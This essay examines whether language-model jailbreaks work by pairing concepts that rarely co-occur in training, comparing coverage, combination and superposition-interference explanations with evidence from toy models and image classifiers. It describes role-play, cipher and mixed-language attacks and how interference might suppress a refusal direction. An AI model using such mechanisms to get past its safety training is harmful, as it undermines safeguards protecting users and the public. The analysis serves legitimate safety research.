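# Do jailbreaks work by combining concepts that language models rarely see together?

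## What exactly is being claimed?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Usually the harmful request stays the same and only its presentation changes. For example, someone might set it in a piece of fiction, write it in cipher, or spread it over several languages. One proposed explanation for why this works is that a model's internal representations suit the combinations of concepts found in its training text and fail on combinations that rarely appeared there. As stated, this is almost impossible to test, because "rarely" may describe a single element of the prompt or a pairing of elements, and "training" covers stages that differ enormously in size and content.

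### Training, refusal and jailbreaks

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, which comes first and uses by far the most data, the network learns to predict how books, web pages, code and forum threads continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this simple task produces so much ability. To continue a half-worked multiplication correctly, for instance, a network needs the algorithm for multiplication. Post-training then adjusts the network on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing good replies and discouraging bad ones. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It uses far less text than pretraining does, and the text is less varied.

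In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define an attack as submitting a modified version of a prompt that the model should refuse. The attack succeeds if the reply is on topic for the original prompt and fails if the model refuses. They label all other replies unclear, including those that show the model did not understand. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply, as judged by a rule like this one.

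This rule ignores whether the answer is correct, so an attack could score well while producing nonsense, though Wei and colleagues remark that, anecdotally, the answers often looked accurate. People also don't fully agree on what counts as a refusal. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the three annotators for WildGuard, a safety-moderation project, reached an agreement score of 0.72 on refusal, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

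Three kinds of attack recur in the literature. Role-play attacks ask the model to adopt a persona that would comply, such as Anthropic's example of an "evil AI". Encoding attacks write the request in a cipher or another transformed script that the model can still decode. Language attacks write the request in a language with little training data, or mix several languages in one prompt.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, a 2026 paper, describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which changing the surface form of a request but not its intent shifts the output away from refusal. A successful jailbreak removes the refusal but leaves the model's ability to answer mostly intact. Wei and colleagues make this the main difference between jailbreaks and the older adversarial examples, which are inputs that trick a classifier into an error.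 Any explanation in which unusual inputs confuse the network has to account for why the confusion is so selective.

### Activations, features and directions

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. One can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. For Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, the space has 4,096 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses "is in French" as its standard example.

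Many researchers think that networks encode each feature as a direction in activation space, and that how far the activations lie along that direction gives the feature's strength. If so, a layer's activations are roughly the sum of the directions of all active features, each scaled by its feature's strength. There is decent evidence for this. Researchers have found directions for languages, board positions and places, and when they shift the activations along one of these directions, the output changes accordingly.

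Activating one feature changes the reading of another if their directions overlap, but not if they are at right angles. This change is called interference. Some overlap is unavoidable because networks store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is known as superposition. The refusal direction, whose activation causes the model to refuse, matters more than most for jailbreaks.

### Measuring an unusual combination

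Two concepts may seldom appear together simply because one of them seldom appears at all. To separate these cases, compare how often the concepts a and b occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))

A ratio of 1 means that they meet as often as chance predicts. A combination is atypical when the ratio falls far below 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that role-play occurs in 1% of pretraining texts and some dangerous topic in 0.1%. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 0.001% of texts. If they actually occur together in only 0.0001%, the ratio of observed to expected is 0.1, so the pairing is ten times rarer than independence would predict. A pairing that is "atypical" in this sense can still appear in many texts. In a corpus of a billion texts, it would appear in 1,000 instead of the expected 10,000, which is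 still a good deal of material to learn from.

By contrast, suppose an obscure encoding occurs in one text in a million. Chance then predicts that one text in the billion will contain both the encoding and the dangerous topic. If the corpus contains exactly one, the ratio is 1, so the combination is not atypical by this measure, even though it appears only once. Its rarity comes entirely from the encoding. An attack that works by such an encoding is therefore evidence about rare ingredients, but not yet about rare pairings.

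Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used the logarithm of this ratio, known as pointwise mutual information, to study CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. They counted word pairs in the 400 million captions of CLIP's training set. Then they generated about 200,000 images, each showing an object to recognise next to another object, with pairs drawn from the whole range of ratios. CLIP recognised the same object less often when the pair had a lower ratio. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest ratios than for the 5% with the highest, and it correlated with the logarithm of the ratio at 0.97. Using a bigger network hardly helped, since the gap was 14.8 points for the smallest network they tried and 13.4 for the largest.

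So how often two concepts appear together can matter in addition to how often each one appears, at least for image recognition. This is harder to measure for jailbreaks. Qu and Xie could let one caption word stand for one concept, but no single word identifies role-play. They also had to train their own version of one system, because OpenAI has not published the training data for its CLIP. And the ratio for a given jailbreak is not necessarily low. Crime fiction is a large genre, so role-play may well appear with dangerous topics more often than chance predicts.

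### Rare at which stage?

Writers on jailbreaks often call the inputs "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data. Because models go through both pretraining and safety training, the phrase is ambiguous unless the writer says which stage is meant. Wei and colleagues give the clearest case, a request written in a standard text encoding. Large models learn such encodings during pretraining well enough to follow instructions written in them. Safety training probably contains no harmful requests in that form, so the model has not been trained to refuse them. The input is therefore out-of-distribution for safety training but not for pretraining. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. They distinguish it from a separate failure, competing objectives, in which the prompt brings refusal into conflict with the model's other training goals.

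The distinction also limits how strange a jailbreak can be, because a working one has to be close enough to the pretraining data to make sense to the model. If the wrapping were foreign to pretraining as well, the model could not interpret the request, and the outcome would count as unclear.

### The coverage account

According to the coverage account, jailbreaks work because safety training contained too few inputs like them. On this account, a single element that was rare in safety training is enough, without any unusual combination, provided that pretraining taught the model to handle it.

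The account predicts that adding examples of an attack type to safety training will close the gap, and that more varied examples will close more of it. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports a result consistent with the second prediction. Its method trains a model to draft an answer and then check it. A model trained on several types of jailbreak resisted two unseen attack methods better than one trained on a single collection. The broader training set was also larger (about 80,000 examples versus 63,000), but size probably wasn't decisive, because 500 examples already gave strong resistance in a separate comparison.

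It would count against the coverage account if an attack type kept succeeding after safety training had covered it thoroughly, or if models with the same safety training failed in different places. There is some evidence for the second. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares models of about a billion parameters, built with the same data recipe and taught to refuse using the same safety data. Models built from the same pretrained network were more alike in which jailbreaks broke them than models from separately pretrained networks. The gap in similarity was 0.175, and it was 0.178 when the experimenters replaced the safety data with other public data. Something the network acquired before safety training therefore helps determine where refusal fails. This rules out only the strictest coverage account, in which the safety data alone determines the weak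 points. Coverage could still determine which kinds of input are risky, with pretraining affecting which of them get through.

### The combination account

According to the combination account, the model handles each ingredient well alone and fails because the combination is rare. It would refuse the plain request, and it would also refuse a role-play version if the topic were common in role-play, but it would comply if the topic were rare there. The ratio has to be computed over the pretraining data. With safety data, the claim would be that safety training lacked examples of the combination, which is the coverage account.

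The account predicts that attacks succeed more often as the ratio falls, with the frequency of each ingredient held fixed. An attack that succeeds because of one ingredient alone would not support the account, and the account would be wrong if typical pairings got past refusal as often as atypical ones.

Retraining cannot decide between the combination account and the coverage account. Both predict that adding examples of a pairing to the training data will help, because the pairing is then no longer rare. A better test would compare many pairings that are equally absent from safety training but differ in how typical they are of pretraining data. On the combination account, the model's safeguards should fail more often on the atypical pairings, while the coverage account gives no reason to expect a difference.

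The combination account also needs to explain why refusal would be more fragile than comprehension. CLIP got the answer wrong when given an unusual pairing, whereas a jailbroken model gets the answer right but doesn't refuse. The coverage account can explain this because pretraining, which taught the model to answer, covered a wider range of inputs than safety training, which taught it to refuse.

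### The interference account

On the interference account, models fail on rare combinations of concepts because features that seldom occur together share directions. Wilkinson and Anley give the fullest written version in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*. When two features often occur together, any harmful overlap between them causes errors during training, so training reduces the overlap. Overlap between features that never occur together causes no errors, so there is little pressure to remove it. An attacker who combines such features could then shift the model's reading of another feature that is absent from the input, or weaken one that is present. Wilkinson and Anley suggest that the refusal direction might be weakened in this way.

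The researchers showed the effect only in a small classifier of handwritten digits. In a language model, the features of a prompt arise at different words, and the network would have to gather them in one place before they could interfere. The researchers leave open whether an attacker can make that happen.

This account implies the combination account, since it explains why rare conjunctions fail. The combination account does not imply this one. Even if the two concepts' directions are at right angles, a model might fail on a rare conjunction because it never learned how the concepts bear on each other. The coverage account does not depend on either of the other two.

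Unlike the bare combination account, the interference account predicts that models will fail more often on pairings with more overlap, even when the pairings are equally rare. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested a prediction of this form on tasks unrelated to jailbreaks. They took two-step factual questions, such as the birth year of the author of a given novel, and kept those where the model could answer each step separately. They measured how much the two steps' representations overlapped, using only activations from the separate steps. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the combined question fell as overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions. In a toy task with controlled training data, they also checked that co-occurrence in the data did not explain the effect.

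That is good evidence that overlap is correlated with failures of combination. It does not show that the overlap arose because the concepts rarely appeared together in training, which the interference account also claims. To test the account on jailbreaks, one would want to measure the overlap between the concepts an attack combines, and the activation along the refusal direction while the attack runs. It would count against the account if attacks that combine low-overlap concepts succeeded just as often, or if activation along the refusal direction stayed high while the model complied.

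The application to jailbreaks also appears in a 2026 forum comment on the essay by Marks and colleagues, who had suggested that near-gibberish strings found by computer search make a model comply by exploiting "bugs" in the network. The commenter offered another possible explanation. A network benefits from giving related concepts similar directions, but it can also reuse the same part of the space for two concepts that never occur together in training, because the overlap then never matters. A jailbreak that forces the two to occur together might exploit the resulting crosstalk. The commenter had heard this "unproven theory" elsewhere and proposed it for some of the machine-made strings, not for role-play, ciphers or mixed languages.

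The comment adds that such jailbreaks might work on unrelated models if similar training data leads to similar representations. Stevinson and colleagues found in their synthetic experiments that the share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature directions became more alike. But the small language models that broke on different jailbreaks despite a shared data recipe seem to be evidence against the comment's suggestion. The interference account is compatible with both results if the directions matched in one case and differed in the other, so neither result tests it until someone measures the directions in the language models.

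## How could concepts that rarely meet come to share directions?

The interference account assumes that, during training, a network learns overlapping directions for two features if they seldom occur in the same input. Researchers can check this properly only when they know every feature in advance, so most of the evidence comes from tiny networks trained on artificial data.

### Five features in two dimensions

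*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. Its network is trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. It compresses the list by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's value. To recover a feature, it measures how far this sum lies along that feature's direction, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called a ReLU. Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce the squared error between the original and recovered values, with more weight on errors in more important features.

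The experimenters invent the data, so they control how often each feature occurs. A feature is absent with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five features and two dimensions, the network stores more features as sparsity rises. When all the features are always present, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse they are.

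An even smaller case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension, with one pointing up and the other down. If only the first is active, the sum is +1, and the ReLU correctly returns 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. It also works if only the second is active. If both are active, the sum is 0, and the ReLU incorrectly returns 0 for both.

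In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the error that results when two features share a direction. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², because the network makes two errors of size 1 whenever both features occur. Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p, so sharing produces less error whenever p is below one half. At p = 1%, sharing reduces the expected error from 0.01 to 0.0002, a factor of fifty, and all of the remaining error occurs on inputs that contain both features.

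The features do not have to be independent for sharing to help. If they are equally common, sharing a direction adds a loss of 2 × P(a and b), which is less than the loss from dropping one of them as long as fewer than half of one feature's appearances include the other. This loss depends on how often the features appear together, not on the ratio that defines an atypical combination. The obscure encoding and the dangerous topic in the earlier example had a ratio of 1 but appeared together only once in a billion texts, so giving them separate directions would barely reduce the loss. The interference account should therefore predict trouble for such pairs too, and a test of it would need the raw number of co-occurrences as well as the ratio.

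### Which features end up opposite each other

Real features are not independent, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on data in which some features always occurred together and others never did. The networks had two dimensions to work with. When the data had two pairs of features whose members never occurred together, the networks put the members of each pair in opposite directions. When the members of each pair always occurred together, the networks put them at right angles. With three such pairs, that arrangement no longer fit in two dimensions, and the networks put the members of each pair side by side. When the features were less sparse, the networks sometimes merged the members of a pair into a single feature.

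A larger network had ten dimensions to represent two sets of ten features, and the features in each set always occurred together. Their directions were nearly at right angles within each set, so the features that the network had to read at the same time barely overlapped. Most of the overlap was between the two sets.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, tested a situation closer to the one the interference account describes. They used two sets of 100 features, and each input contained two features from the same set, never one from each. Overlaps between the sets varied more than overlaps within them, and some were very large and negative. This is the pattern the interference account requires, because it shows that features that never appeared together in training can interfere strongly. The researchers call the work very preliminary.

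A wider spread of overlaps also means that some pairs may interfere strongly and others hardly at all. If language models are similar, rare pairings should fail inconsistently, so an experiment that tests only a few could easily give a misleading result.

There is also reason to doubt that refusal would share its direction with other concepts. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in the pentagon occur more often, the other features moved away from it. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, likewise found that the most important features were nearly at right angles, while less important ones overlapped more. Safety training presumably makes refusal important, so its direction might overlap less with others. But safety training is small enough that it may leave most of the arrangement from pretraining in place. The toy models can't settle this because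 they have only one stage of training.

### What a reading picks up

Suppose that a layer's activations are exactly the sum of its active features' directions, that each direction has length 1, and that the network reads a feature by measuring the activations along its direction. Stevinson and colleagues give the resulting formula:

reading of feature j = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all other active features i

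Here a_j is the strength of feature j, and the terms after it are interference from other active features, where a_i is the strength of feature i. The product v_j · v_i is the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions, so it is 0 when they are at right angles, 1 when they are identical and −1 when they are opposite.

For example, three features could have directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. Suppose each active feature has strength 1, and later layers treat a feature as present only if its reading is at least 0.6. This threshold is invented, and real networks may not use a sharp cutoff.

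| Active features | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | A |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | none |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

When feature A is active alone, the reading for feature A is 1.0, and the network detects it. Adding B lowers the reading to 0.5, which is below the threshold, and also adding C lowers it to 0. Shi and colleagues, who use the same three directions, point out that the directions in the last row cancel completely, so the activations are identical to those for an empty input and no later computation can tell the two inputs apart.

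The error in the middle row is less serious because a threshold of 0.4 would let the network detect A and B correctly and still make no mistake when only one feature is active. Training on inputs that contain pairs would favour the lower threshold, but if pairs never occur, training would not favour 0.4 over 0.6. A network could therefore learn to handle a rare pairing without moving its feature directions. This is one way safety training on an attack could work even if interference had caused the original failure.

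The table also shows a problem with the interference account. Cosine is symmetric, so if A and B are equally strong and B lowers the reading of A, then A lowers the reading of B by the same amount. In the example the network loses both, whereas a jailbreak removes only the refusal. The account needs a further assumption to explain this difference. Perhaps the reading for refusal is normally close to its threshold, while the readings needed for comprehension are well above theirs. Or perhaps the added concepts overlap with the refusal direction but not with the directions that represent the request. Both are possible, but neither follows from superposition itself.

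### The same sum in 4,096 dimensions

A language model's layer has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. Two directions chosen at random in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B are nearly at right angles. Liu and colleagues expect the typical overlap to shrink as one over the square root of the width, which here gives 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. Arranging the directions carefully cannot remove all overlap when features vastly outnumber dimensions. In that case, at least one pair must overlap by roughly 1/64 or more, according to the Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review.

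A second illustration keeps the strengths of 1 and the threshold of 0.6 but uses random directions. The network now misses a feature if interference lowers its reading by more than 0.4. If every other active feature overlapped with it by exactly 1/64 and lowered the reading, about 26 of them would cause a miss, since 0.4 × 64 = 25.6. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical size of the total grows only with the square root of the number of features. A shift of 0.4 therefore becomes typical at about 655 features (25.6 squared), and even then half of the shifts would raise the reading.

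If a persona and a second language were each a single feature with a typical overlap, adding both to a prompt would move the reading by at most 2/64, or about 0.03. A persona probably activates many features at once, but they would have to push largely in the same direction to matter, and there is no reason to expect that if their directions are random.

If overlaps were random, a rare combination of 30 features would produce no more interference than a common combination of 30, so random overlap cannot explain why unusual prompts in particular would get past refusal. The interference account can explain jailbreaks written in ordinary language only if the overlap is structured. For example, the features of a fictional setting might tend to point against the refusal direction, or a few of them might do so very strongly. Experiments with features that never occur together suggest that training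 can produce such structure in small networks. Whether it does so around refusal in a large network is hard to measure, because researchers first have to estimate the directions of features that nobody has listed.

Inputs that a computer has optimised are different. Stevinson and colleagues point out that interference stays manageable on natural inputs because most features are inactive, but an attacker can construct inputs that activate combinations natural data never produces. Suppose a layer stores a million features in random directions and an attacker can switch on any of them at strength 1. The six that point most strongly against a given feature would each overlap with it by between 4/64 and 5/64, and together they would lower its reading by slightly more than 0.4. An attacker who can choose the features therefore needs about six of them instead of 26.

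Real attackers lack this freedom because they can activate features only through text. Even so, the calculation suggests that interference explains the near-gibberish strings found by automated search more naturally than it explains role-play jailbreaks. People who write jailbreaks by hand also try many variants, but far fewer than an automated search does.

The number of features active at once also matters. Garg and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, proved that the number of features a layer can store and still read by simple projection can grow exponentially with its width, provided that few are active together. But to guarantee accurate readings for every possible combination, the width has to grow almost with the square of the number of active features. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a network might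 do much better on average. Still, it suggests another explanation for some attacks that combine many ingredients. They might activate too many features at once for a layer to read accurately, even if every pair of those features were common.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, provides some evidence of unwanted links in a trained language model, though the model has only one layer and 256 dimensions. The researchers rewrote the model as a large set of explicit links between tokens (the word fragments it processes), internal features and outputs. On the direct path from input to output, the strongest link from the fragment "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the link only makes predictions worse. The researchers attribute this link to compression, since all the links have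 to pass through the same 256 dimensions.

The link does very little damage, however, because other paths through the model outweigh it. Its effect on the output is about a thousandth that of the most influential links from the same fragment. Across the whole model, removing the least influential 70% of links hardly changed the quality of the predictions. A strong link between things that never appear together can therefore be almost harmless in a language model. These measurements come from ordinary training text, though. An input that weakened the competing paths might let such a link have more effect, but the experiment did not include a search for such inputs.

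### When interference helps

In the 2022 picture, interference is noise. A network reduces it by spreading its directions out, then filters what remains with the ReLU. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this picture is incomplete when features are correlated, as they are in real text. They kept the compress-and-recover design but used words as features. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. They recorded which of these words occurred in each of about 1.6 million training passages, ignoring order and repetition.

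In the trained networks, the directions for words that often appear together overlapped in a way that helped. For example, "December" raised the reading of "Christmas", which was usually correct when both were in the passage. When a passage mentioned all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly canceled. The months formed a circle in calendar order, matching how often they occur together. A decoder without a ReLU could recover them almost perfectly, even though none was at right angles to another.

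The network needed help from related words to recover some words accurately. With no other word present, it recovered "Christmas" at only 0.2 instead of the correct value of 1, and it barely recovered "Beatles" at all. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words brought its reading closer to the correct value. To avoid detecting "Beatles" in every passage about similar music, the network applies a negative bias that cancels the support from related words when the word itself is missing. This bias also weakens the reading when the word appears in an unusual context. In an extreme case, the network recovers "mbar", a unit of air pressure, with the help of words such as "barometric" but fails to recover it in an unusual context.

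Helpful overlap was most prominent in narrow layers and in networks trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. With enough dimensions, the features moved to right angles and no longer overlapped. Both kinds of interference can occur in one network and even affect the same word, as with "Beatles". Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of which kind will dominate. They also acknowledge that a network for recovering unordered words leaves out much of what a language model represents.

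The two pictures give different reasons why a rare combination might fail. In the older one, features that never occur together can point in opposite directions, so they weaken each other when an unusual input contains both. In the newer one, a feature can read weakly because the features that usually accompany it are missing, even if it doesn't overlap with the concept that replaced them. The weak reading then comes from overlap between concepts that *often* occur together. That would support the combination account but not the interference account, which attributes failures to shared directions between concepts that rarely occur together.

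The newer account also doesn't give much reason to expect features that never occur together to oppose each other, at least when both are rare. In that account, helpful overlap follows correlation. If two features each occur in 0.1% of passages and never together, their correlation is about −0.001, almost the same as the zero correlation of independent features. Training on correlations alone would barely distinguish features that never occur together from features that do so only by chance. Any strong opposition between such rare features would have to come from the older mechanism, in which the ReLU prevents negative overlap from causing errors as long as only one of the two is active.

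To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could add the foreign concept to a request that a model reliably refuses, without changing the request's wording or context. If the concepts cancel, activation along the refusal direction should fall. If the problem is missing support, activation should stay about the same, but fall when the experimenter instead removes the familiar context without adding anything foreign. Missing support seems a poor explanation for role-play, which often leaves the request's wording in place, but it is more plausible for ciphers, which remove every familiar word.

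## Are adversarial inputs bugs, useful features or interference?

Most of the evidence that an attacker can exploit interference comes from image classifiers. Researchers have known for about a decade that a tiny change to a photograph, even one a person can't see, can make a network misclassify it, but they still disagree about why.

Suppose a classifier f labels an image x correctly. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if δ is no larger than a fixed limit ε, the correct label stays the same, and f gives a different one. The limit usually applies either to the largest change in any pixel or to the length of δ as a vector. Attackers mostly find δ using projected gradient descent. They calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's error, shift all the pixels slightly to increase that error, trim the total change if it exceeds ε, and repeat.

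Attacks computed for one network often work on another, separately trained network. Researchers call this transfer, and any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for it. One view is that adversarial examples are bugs, meaning flaws in how a particular network fits its data. Another is that networks rely on patterns that help with classification but are easy to alter. A third is that adversarial examples come from interference between features in superposition.

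### Useful patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for useful patterns. It defines a feature as any number computed from an image, whether or not a network represents it. In a two-class problem where the label y is +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, which means that f tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every image, within the limit, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For example, the shape of a dog's ears might be robust, while a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of dogs might not be. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor the ears over the texture for being robust.

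To test this, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to build a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they would alter a photograph of a dog slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", even though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing from them about real cats.

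| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, every class given one fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row has the lowest accuracy but is the strongest evidence. In that version every dog has the label "cat", so the visible dog is a reliable sign of "cat". A network that learned from what people can see would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The new network reached 43.7%, so it must have relied heavily on the invisible alterations, and those must resemble something in real photographs.

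Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images so that it learns to resist them, and then built a set of images containing mainly the features that this network used. A network given only ordinary training on those images was fairly resistant to attack. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

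This view also explains transfer. If the fragile patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to pick up the same ones. The researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. Attacks computed for the ResNet-50 worked most often on the designs that learned most from those images.

### What the replies changed

The paper drew several published replies, some with new experiments. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the alterations carried faint traces of robust features. A simple classifier that used only ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the images with random wrong labels, so leakage explains part of that result. With fixed wrong labels it reached 6.8%, which is below chance, and Goh concluded that leakage does not explain the fixed-label result.

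Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, doubted that the images needed to be altered. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labelled them with its mistaken answers. A new network trained on these unaltered images with those labels classified 49.7% of ordinary images correctly. Wallace argued that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly reconstructs the old one. In reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that the new network recovers the old one's features, but said it could become accurate on real photographs only if those features were useful for classifying them.

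The most serious challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran constructed attacks that fool one network while ten others, trained for the same task, still classify the image correctly. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary ones, but they fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment. A network trained on the special attacks scored 2.5% on correctly labelled photographs, while one trained on ordinary attacks scored 23.7%. The first network had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, so the alterations taught it nothing useful.

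Nakkiran also showed how a bug can arise when the data contains no fragile pattern. The task was to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a little noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A simple rule solves it and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on nearly every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

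Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They also pointed out that the attacks that failed to transfer were the same ones from which a new network learned nothing, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. That seems right, and it means that each explanation can be true of different attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction, reserving the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

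### Interference as a third explanation

Neither side of that exchange explains how a network's internal representation turns a small change in the input into a large change in the output. Interference offers a mechanism in which an attacker makes many small changes, each slightly activating a feature that overlaps with the targeted one, and their effects on the targeted feature add up.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if we ignore biases and ReLUs. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible. Each feature's direction has length 1 and typically overlaps with each of the others by about 0.2. An attacker who can change the features by a total length of η shifts the target's reading most by changing every feature, including the target, in proportion to its overlap with the target. The reading then shifts by η times the square root of 1 + 99 × 0.2², or about 2.2η,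 compared with η if the features didn't overlap. The squared shift is about five times larger, which matches the number of features per dimension.

Elhage and colleagues found much the same relationship in toy networks. They limited the attack to a tenth of the average input's length and measured how much worse the network became at recovering its inputs. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

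This kind of weakness differs from a bug caused by too little data, because Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition can remain the best solution even with unlimited data, as long as the features are sparse. It also differs from what Ilyas and colleagues call a non-robust feature, because the inputs that an attacker changes need not help predict the right answer. The network only has to store them in directions that overlap with the relevant one. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

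In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the case that superposition plays a larger role. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied the amount of superposition by changing how sparse the features were. More superposition generally meant more vulnerability, although vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs. They also tested the reverse by training similar networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one.

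The robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of overlaps matters as well as the total. If so, that would fit the interference account, which depends on structured overlap.

The evidence from a realistic network is weaker because nobody can count its features directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to approximate activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. The autoencoders reproduced the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier, more accurately when the classifier had been through stronger adversarial training. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but Shi and colleagues note that other differences between the networks might explain it. Shi and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated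 the number of features differently and found that adversarial training could increase it when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity.

Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled images, arguing that networks learn from the alterations because these "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". This explanation is possible but incomplete. Suppose the alteration that turned a dog into a "cat" activated features unrelated to cats that merely overlapped with cat features in the first network. A second network could learn to associate those features with the label, but this would not help it recognise real cats unless its own features overlapped in a similar way. If the alteration instead contained patterns found in real cats, the original explanation would be enough. Gorton and Lewis did not run an experiment to distinguish these possibilities.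 Their account could fit Nakkiran's attacks, though, if those exploit overlaps found in only one network.

### Predicting an attack from the directions

If interference causes an attack, researchers should be able to predict the attack from the network's directions before searching for it. Stevinson and colleagues did this with a simple classifier. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the input x into a smaller list of activations, h = Ex, where E is a table of learned weights. It then scores each class c by measuring h along that class's direction, w_c. Because the researchers know the rule for the right answer, they can check that an attack has changed the network's answer without changing the right one.

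Suppose the attacker wants the network to answer class b instead of class a. Adding δ to the input adds Eδ to the activations, so the gap between the two scores changes by

(w_b − w_a) · Eδ = δ · g, where g = Eᵀ(w_b − w_a).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for a given length of δ, δ · g is largest only when δ points the same way as g, so the best attack of that length is a scaled copy of g. In the trained networks, the input evidence for each class produced activations roughly along that class's own direction, so the best attack changes the evidence for any class c in proportion to w_c · (w_b − w_a).

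In an example from the paper, class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has the direction (0, 1), and an attacker wants to move the answer from class 1 to class 2. If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, halfway between them, its overlap with the difference (−1, 1) is zero, and the best attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 instead points along (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −√2, and the attack reduces the evidence for class 3 more than it changes the evidence for either of the other classes. Both networks store three classes in two dimensions but arrange the directions differently, so the amount of compression alone cannot determine the attack.

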